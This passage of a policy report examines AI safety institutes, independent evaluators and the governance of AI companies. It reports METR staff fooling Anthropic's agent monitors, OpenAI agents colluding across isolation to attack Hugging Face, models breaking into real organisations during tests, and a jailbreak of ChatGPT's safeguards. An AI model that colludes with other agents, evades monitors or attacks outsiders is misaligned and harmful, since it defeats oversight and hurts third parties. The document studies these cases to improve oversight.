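UK AISI has also replaced most of its first leaders. In 2025 Ilott was promoted within the technology department, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete replaced him, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete is a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

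Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September, citing personal circumstances, and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). Hogarth was still chair in May. Ilott now leads an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026)). The government has abolished the technology department, although the institute's website still listed it as the parent department at the end of November.

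Despite this, UK AISI seems to have kept its access to the top of government. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, asked it to publish a letter in which de Zoete and Burnikell had briefed him on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though they remained highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

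The letter came out on 30 November, the same day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

This is good evidence of influence but less good evidence of independence, because Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 and the letter helped him argue for one. A harder test of independence would be a letter saying that the government's own use of AI was unsafe, or that ministers should delay a popular deal with a developer.

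### The two institutes side by side

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year, with a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million a year |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own; part of a government department; no power to regulate | No statute of its own; part of NIST; no power to regulate |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) below senior leaders | The ordinary federal scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025 |
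| Political backing | Three prime ministers from two parties | Strong under Biden; renamed twice and without a settled head under Trump |
| Model access | Voluntary; the only government body outside America with early access to Anthropic's Mythos | Voluntary; agreements with developers since 2024 and a role in the White House's testing framework |
| Published work | Regular test results and research, though much stays private | Evaluations of Chinese models; reports stopped by August 2026 |

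The annual British and American figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British, which is almost the same ratio. The New York Times reported a total of £360 million in government money for UK AISI, without specifying the period. The extra £120 million was part of the October 2026 budget (AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

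Pay explains less of the difference than one might expect. The maximum salary for most British staff was almost the same in dollars as the top of the ordinary American scale, though special hiring rules let American agencies pay some experts more. But the same salary is less attractive in America, because the companies offering millions are mostly based there and a researcher can join one without moving abroad.

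Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. But when asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems and did not promise any new powers (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). CAISI, however, belongs to the Commerce Department, which does have statutory powers over developers. In June 2026 the department took Anthropic's models off foreign markets for weeks, which the British government has not done to any developer.

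That power may also affect British access to models. Leading developers asked that UK AISI not receive their models until the American centre had checked them, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, a summary of an article in The Guardian. This second-hand claim needs confirmation. If it is right, the better-funded British institute has to wait for the weaker American one because the US government can punish the companies.

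Both bodies have tested Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI also published assessments of both models, but NDTV reported that CAISI had revealed little about how it evaluates AI systems, which makes its results harder to check.

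### Does leadership explain the difference?

The difference in the two institutes' initial funding did not depend on who led them. Sunak's government had promised £100 million before it appointed Hogarth, and the American institute would have started with about $10 million whoever ran it. Hogarth does deserve credit for how he spent the money.

In 2024, when both governments wanted their institutes to succeed, the two achieved fairly similar results. Both had hired distinguished researchers and were testing new models before release. If anything, Kelly's American institute achieved more for its money. The two diverged only after January 2025, when the new American administration turned against its predecessor's approach to AI, while the new British government kept most of what it had inherited.

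Neither institute had its own statute, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why the American institute fared so much worse. Nobody in Britain tried to use the freedom this left them. But the lack of a statute may still have mattered in America, where officials could rename the body, remove a director in days and move its staff without asking Congress. A fixed term like the one that protects the head of Naval Reactors would at least have made the director harder to remove.

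Different appointments might have helped protect the American institute. Kelly came straight from Biden's White House and had helped to write an order that Trump had promised to repeal. At the British institute, Hogarth had no party role and Ilott was a career official. Having the head of GCHQ on the advisory board also made the institute look like a security matter, which governments of either party tend to take seriously. These choices probably made it easier for Labour ministers to keep the people already there.

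Fall's experience suggests that this would not have been enough in Washington. He had served in Trump's first administration and had no link to Anthropic or to Biden's order, yet the White House left his centre out of Gold Eagle and he was gone in three months. CAISI also had supporters in the president's party. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote in support of its research (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing. But Congress did not go as far for CAISI as the Senate had for Rickover in 1953, when it held up a whole promotion list to save his career, and CAISI remained without a permanent director.

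Britain's changes of leadership point the same way. If UK AISI had depended on its first director and chief scientist, one would expect it to lose influence as they left. Instead its budget went up. The AI security incidents of 2026 help to explain this, since they made any competent testing body more valuable to a worried prime minister. The same incidents did not bring CAISI more money, however, so they mattered only where the government already wanted such a body. (Most of the British departures are only months old, and de Zoete and Leung were there at the beginning, so it is too early to say that the institute can do without its founders.)

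Politics therefore explains most of the gap in money and stability. Leadership better explains how quickly Britain hired good people with the money it had. Hogarth persuaded researchers to leave companies that paid far more, while another chair with £100 million and access to the prime minister might have spent the money on consultants. His recruiting probably made UK AISI more useful to later ministers, and so harder to close, but there is no second British institute under a different chair to compare it with.

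### Why the same employer helps and hurts

Leung's past work at OpenAI helped her become the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, reporting directly to him (Civil Service World's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Burns apparently lost his job within a week because he had worked at Anthropic. Both reactions can be reasonable, because having worked at an AI company can be evidence of two different things.

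Suppose that 100 people could run an institute and that 20 of them have worked at a particular AI company. These numbers are invented:

| | Worked at the company (20) | Did not (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well | 16 (80%) | 20 (25%) |
| Would go easy on the company | 6 (30%) | 4 (5%) |

A researcher deciding whether to join the institute wants a director who understands the work, and is right to be encouraged by a candidate from the company. A politician who fears favouritism is right to be six times as worried about that candidate as about one from elsewhere. Refusing everyone from the company would exclude 6 of the 10 candidates who would favour the company, but also 16 of the 36 who would do the job well. The more the expertise is concentrated in a few companies, the more capable candidates such a ban would exclude.

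The American reaction to Burns does not quite fit this example. He had also worked at OpenAI, but the reports of his removal mention only Anthropic. A government that feared capture by the industry would have objected to both. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, so it was probably more worried about loyalty to an opponent than about leniency towards developers in general. Candidates can do little about this, because they cannot know which companies will be in dispute with the president when the job comes up.

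Researchers do not always see such ties as a qualification either. Scientists at NIST, an agency whose reputation rests on neutral measurement, were reportedly among those who objected to Christiano. They objected more to his links to a movement than to his past employers. They may have valued AI expertise less than people at an AI safety group would, because their own standing did not depend on it.

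Leaders can remove some ties more easily than others. Hogarth sold his shares, at great expense, and Christiano could resign from Anthropic's trust. But leaders cannot get rid of friendships, or of the way a company taught them to think about risk, in the same way. Irving described this influence on his thinking when he wrote about his "AI lab blinders". An institute can ask staff to stay out of decisions about a recent employer. It can also recruit from several rival companies, as UK AISI has, so that its staff's friendships are not all at one company, but this does not help if the companies share the same blind spot.

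Unwelcome findings about a leader's former employer are probably the most convincing evidence of the leader's independence. While Leung, formerly of OpenAI, was still chief technology officer, Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, and UK AISI let a newspaper report it. Burns never had the chance to produce such evidence.

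## Evaluators and auditors

UK AISI can ask ministers for help when a developer is slow to cooperate, but private evaluators cannot. They need companies to grant them access and the public to believe they are independent. Discretion helps them get access but makes the public suspicious.

A company can capture an evaluator by paying fees the evaluator needs to stay open, or by deciding which evaluators get access and whether they are invited back. METR refuses money from AI companies but still depends on them for access. Its staff have said openly that this dependence affected how they wrote up their best-known investigation.

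### METR's first years

METR began as ARC Evals, a team that Beth Barnes led inside the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group. Its first listed evaluation, in March 2023, covered GPT-4 and Claude. That December the team ended what it called its incubation period, became a separate non-profit and took its present name, according to METR's *Updates*. The Alignment Research Center had expected the team to become independent, whereas the Future of Humanity Institute never left its host university. In April 2024 Emma Abele became METR's executive director and Barnes became head of research.

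METR soon had to correct people who gave it too much credit, writing in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. The companies had not formally promised to consider its findings before a release, and it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. METR's refusal of the title is decent evidence of its honesty, because a young organisation has a lot to gain from being known as GPT-4's auditor.

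### Money and secrets

METR is funded mainly by donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that this independence is expensive, because METR has to assess increasingly complicated arguments from developers about why their models are safe, so it needs people whom the developers also want to hire and has to pay them accordingly.

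METR's stated bar on donations covers employees but does not mention investors. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, who was an early investor in Anthropic. Developers also give METR a great deal of free access to their models. METR can't pay salaries with this access, so a developer has less influence over it than a paying client would, but losing the access would make its research much more expensive.

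Few evaluators could copy METR's rule, because few have donors on this scale. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), for example, argues that evaluators should receive fair pay.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. Twelve came from partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. METR did the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. METR therefore works without a developer's help mostly on models that anyone can download.

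To keep companies' secrets, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR's *How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control (Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*). That is better than letting companies edit the conclusions, but a company could still make a conclusion look weak by not letting METR publish the evidence for it.

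METR was also working inside companies well before the industry promised to welcome evaluators. In early 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks at Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the attempts almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same (METR, *June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

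### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skill. On 28 July METR published its case for independent investigations of such incidents and explained what access investigators would need (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI to investigate the attack.

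*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. At first they had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. They checked the larger set by taking 100 messages at random and looking in it for the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity. They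 also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers.

They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or search the company's systems for themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and anything after 13 July. It also left out three subjects from METR's earlier proposal, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose during training.

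METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warned that these agents were often unreliable and that their work was hard to check.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than a hundred. In return, the published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This statement is useful because an evaluator that cannot publish a fact can still tell readers whether something important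 is missing.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. There was no payment, so this is a mild case of influence through appointment. Readers know about it only because the investigators admitted it.

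Critics mostly blamed OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to the company setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board can demand when it investigates American air accidents. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams also called for a federal body with power to compel documents and testimony. When Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its security incidents, the company cited METR's and Redwood's work among other documents, which shows that a developer can use an evaluator's reputation for purposes the evaluator did not choose. Casar called the response insufficient. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted what the investigators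 could see.

The investigation does not seem to have ended METR's access to OpenAI. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI let METR back in after one embarrassing report and let it publish another, so it probably was not choosing METR for leniency. But the attack on Hugging Face was already public, and OpenAI badly needed a credible outsider.

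### The Gujarat experiment

There is no experiment on AI evaluators, but economists have tested what happens when a polluting factory can no longer choose its auditor. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required certain factories to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, described a two-year trial of an alternative. They worked with 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

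1. Each factory got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Other engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of the usual spread between factories), and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

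Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The false reports therefore came largely from the incentives rather than a shortage of honest auditors. The experiment cannot show which rule had the largest effect, because the researchers introduced the first three together.

### What could transfer to AI

Central payment should transfer fairly easily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for "independent verification organisations", which are licensed private bodies that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. A law would make companies pay into a common fund, and an administrator independent of those companies would choose and pay the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues all belong to an evaluation foundation,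 so they would benefit if demand for evaluation grew.

They cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American listed companies fund through compulsory fees. That precedent covers only part of the plan, because the fees pay for the body that inspects auditors, while each company still hires its own auditor.

Random assignment is harder to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had plenty of auditors who all took similar measurements, but an expert on biological weapons cannot stand in for someone who studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee choose evaluators by competence, and rotate the work or hold a competition when several qualify. This brings back some of the discretion that random assignment removed in Gujarat. They try to limit the danger by setting fixed terms for committee members and barring companies and applicants from voting.

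How often would somebody need to repeat an evaluator's tests? Suppose that an evaluator gains G from a lenient report, perhaps in future contracts, and loses L if a back-check exposes it. If the chance of a back-check is p, leniency stops paying when

p × L > G

If somebody repeats one evaluation in ten, the penalty for an evaluator caught cheating has to be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter it. A licensing body could impose a penalty that large by withdrawing the evaluator's licence.

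A back-check also requires the tested model to still be available. Inspectors can measure a factory chimney again a week later, but a developer may have changed or withdrawn its model by then. No second team could have questioned the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Developers would have to keep a copy of every version that an evaluator tested. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

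The regulator in the experiment could also punish factories for breaking a legal limit, which is presumably why more truthful audits led to less pollution. AI evaluators could report just as truthfully and change little if nobody has to act on their findings.

### The new audit laws

Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The law leaves the choice of auditor open. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority designated to approve them. If a developer hires and pays its own auditor, someone will have to decide how that auditor can count as financially independent.

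Under California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, a state agency designates verification organisations that can demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, so the public will at least know who they are.

Connecticut has a voluntary pilot with up to five approved organisations, and companies that pass can use the result in their defence in civil cases. Suppose each of the five is honest but would wrongly pass an unsafe system 10 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A company that has to accept one assigned organisation has a 10 per cent chance of an undeserved pass. If it can try all five and use the best result, its chance is

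1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

The company's freedom to choose raises the chance to 41 per cent, even though no evaluator did anyone a favour. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around in the same way when a credit rating agency refused their securities the top rating. Publishing every evaluation a company commissions, including abandoned ones, would remove much of this advantage.

Six US House members from both parties proposed compulsory audits, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have evaluators licensed by CAISI, which has no permanent director. An evaluator could then lose its licence for annoying the administration, so the licensing body also needs protection from politics.

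### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed independent evaluators, with access like an employee's, before releasing new models. Such an evaluator can see how people make decisions and ask for a document as soon as somebody mentions it. But these pledges are voluntary, so a developer can withdraw them. In the same month, Anthropic declined to give UK AISI its latest model (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)).

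Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues cite this as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for its own evaluation, and report that disputes over what evaluators may publish had already begun by October. They would also ban evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. The ban would be particularly costly for a consulting firm, whose main business is selling advice.

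Embedded evaluators need both access and protection from dismissal. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove posts, has some protection. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust and cannot take the money back. The trust holds the members' contracts, and trustees must agree before anyone ends one, so Meta can't quickly dismiss a member over an awkward ruling. Meta still decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

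### Brundage's institute

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which has tried to make evaluators' access to models less dependent on trust. Evaluators do not want developers to see their questions, because developers could train their models to answer them, and developers do not want to hand over their models. In a pilot with Google, AVERI tested Gemini without Google seeing the questions or AVERI receiving the model. The hardware produced evidence of which program had run, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

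The method could let developers admit evaluators they would not trust with their secrets, which would weaken their excuse for choosing only friendly ones. But it still required some trust in Google. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and neither published a safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how Gemini performed. AVERI has also proposed four levels of audit, which would help readers tell a brief outside test from a deep inspection.

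The table compares the main arrangements. "Probably" marks an inference from who commissions the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's partnerships | METR and the developer agree | METR's donors; developers provide free model use | Nobody | Either side can walk away |
| AVERI's pilot | AVERI and Google agreed | Probably each side, for its own work | Nobody | Probably either side |
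| Embedded evaluators | The developer | The developer, in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture | Nobody | Probably the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | No named authority | Probably the developer |
| California SB 813 | Probably the client | Probably the client | Government Operations Agency | Probably the client; the agency controls the designation |
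| California AB 1405 | Probably the client | Probably the client | Nobody; auditors only register | Probably the client |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | A designation body | The designation body can revoke the designation |

Only the last arrangement takes both payment and appointment out of the developer's hands, and nobody has enacted it.

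### When a test harms outsiders

Evaluators can also lose trust through their own mistakes. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic had worked on the tests with Irregular, an outside security firm. The mistake harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part, whereas an ordinary evaluation mistake misleads the people who read the results.

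Such an error gives outsiders a reason to doubt the evaluator's other work, since a firm that has lost control of a test may also have misread one. However, it is weak evidence about the firm's independence, because an evaluator free of all commercial pressure can still set up a test badly. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer and an evaluator run a test together, because each can reasonably say that it relied on the other. Rickover addressed this problem by making one named person responsible for each project, and evaluation contracts could do the same.

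At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that a first scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It also described two attacks on its systems that year and said it believed the attackers had accessed nothing sensitive. Evaluators that disclose their failures look worse in the short run than those that stay silent, so a licensing body should require all evaluators to report failures. The Great American AI Act draft would instead protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Depending on the final wording, an organisation harmed by a careless test might have no claim against the evaluator that ran it.

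### Would strict rules exclude the experts?

People who oppose strict independence rules argue that the rules would leave hardly anyone to carry out evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues accept that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and that much of it overlaps with the companies' own staff and contractors. A former employee may still own shares, but excluding everyone with such a tie might leave evaluations to people whom a developer could easily mislead.

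One reply is that the rules can apply to particular audits instead of whole careers. Suppose 40 people are qualified to audit four developers, and a different ten hold shares in each. A ban on anyone with shares in any developer would leave nobody. If people are barred only from auditing the company whose shares they own, 30 remain for each audit. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, takes this approach and extends it to shares held by immediate family. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists METR staff among the contributors to the standard, so evaluators are helping to write the rules that others will judge them by. Audit-specific rules stop working if most experts have ties to most of the companies.

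The Gujarat results support a second reply, that changing who assigns and pays evaluators should come before excluding people. Audit firms that gave false reports when factories hired them became much more truthful under different rules. But others could check their measurements. An expert who has absorbed a company's view of which risks matter may report every result honestly and still never run the test that would have embarrassed the company. Kalkar and colleagues cite warnings of an intellectual "monoculture" among evaluators and companies' staff, and admit that nobody yet knows how to detect or manage such conflicts.

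They would also widen the pool by training people and bringing in specialists from the fields where organisations use AI. A teacher, for example, can judge an AI tutor without having worked at OpenAI. Such specialists help less with catastrophic risks, where an evaluator may need to know how a developer trains and monitors its models. Training also takes time. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and nobody has yet set up a body to certify the auditors.

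## AI companies founded with safety commitments

The founders of an AI company already have access to its models, and they can write its rules before investors arrive. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used this opportunity to limit what they or a later owner could do with powerful AI. Several of these limits did not hold when keeping them would have meant losing a great deal of money or being unable to keep up with competitors.

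### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement. According to 9to5Google, relaying an investigation by the magazine 1843, the agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI roughly means a system as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, considered Google's offer of the board a strong reason to sell, according to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website.

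DeepMind refused to disclose who sat on the board, though people believed it included the three founders. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether it ever met or overruled anyone. *Book review*, an assessment of a recent history of DeepMind, describes Suleyman as the founder who pressed Google hardest for such a board.

DeepMind's founders later sought a stronger arrangement with Google. DeepMind's managers proposed several options, including a partial spin-off and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google had ended the talks in April 2021. Google left oversight to an ethics board staffed mostly by its own executives. DeepMind told The Verge that it still had "operational autonomy", but in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI laboratory to catch up with ChatGPT.

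Hassabis had also sold the company on the condition that its work not be used in weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts that condition with Google's recent agreement to let the American military use its models for essentially anything, including autonomous weapons. DeepMind's founders had real bargaining power only until they sold the company. Afterwards, Google owned the computers and paid the salaries, and because the founders' agreement with Google was secret, nobody outside could hold Google to it.

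### OpenAI from charity to capped profit

OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind's sale to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. That December, Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges and no "need to generate financial return". This structure looked like a way to prevent a sale like DeepMind's, because a charity has no owner who can sell it.

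OpenAI never received most of the $1 billion it had been pledged. It later said that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million. Meanwhile, the cost of training a leading model kept rising. By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and emails from the lawsuit show them arguing about who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that this could give him absolute control over AGI. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk left the board in February 2018.

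OpenAI published its charter two months later. Its most unusual promise was that OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival was close to building AGI first, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, but OpenAI alone decides whether its conditions are met. It can conclude that a rival is not careful enough, or that the rival's chance of success is only 45 per cent, and nobody else has the standing to dispute it. The definition of AGI has also changed when money depended on it. The charter defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites leaked documents from OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft that instead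 set a threshold of $100 billion in profits. Microsoft was to have no rights to AGI itself, and Fletcher and Khan point out that such a threshold can reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do.

In 2019 OpenAI, then a charity, set up a company that could take investors' money. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. The charity's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its directors could own a stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The charity still had formal control, but the company had come to depend on Microsoft's computers to train its models.

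### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

The directors' reasons came out slowly. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Sutskever, another of the four, testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board made her interim chief executive, and she then worked to bring Altman back.

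The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. It lost because the staff could leave together. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. Later that day, OpenAI employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every employee a job. At least 738 of about 770 employees (96 per cent) signed, and some counts of the final total are slightly higher. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

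An employee share sale was also at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If the threat to leave worked, employees would keep their jobs and could probably sell their shares. If it failed and their colleagues left, they could go with them to Microsoft, or stay and own shares in a company with hardly any staff. Once most people had signed, the rest had little reason not to.

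The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what the staff thought about Altman's honesty or the charity's mission. Many were probably loyal to him, and the board had given them no reason to think he had done anything wrong. Business Insider later reported that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft, so their threat to move there was partly a bluff. The board could not safely test the threat, because a charity whose company had no staff would have had no influence over AI. Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was defensible under the charter but did not win over the people whose savings depended on the company.

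Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted for the dismissal, stayed. The following March, a law firm that had reviewed the events concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

OpenAI's directors might have succeeded in removing Sam Altman if they had published their evidence, warned Microsoft and secured a successor who would not change sides within two days. When John Lehman removed Rickover from Naval Reactors, he had a qualified successor ready, and Rickover's engineers had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

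### The 2025 restructuring

Whether OpenAI kept its promises to its safety researchers depended on its leaders. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on controlling much more capable AI systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never got that share. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. The same month, Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the agreements after the report.

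In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the company. The company would have become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Investors disliked the cap on their returns, and some could demand their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure. Musk was suing to stop the change, and twelve former employees filed a brief supporting him.

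OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce the legal limits on how a charity can give away its assets. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all, and credited discussions with the two offices. It completed the restructuring in October, removing the cap on returns. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft had about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

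The attorneys general also obtained some conditions. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

OpenAI probably would have gone further without the two attorneys general, but in the resulting compromise the charity still gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they had to supervise themselves. The attorneys general can enforce the new conditions, but they can't tell a director how much risk is consistent with the mission.

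### Anthropic's trust

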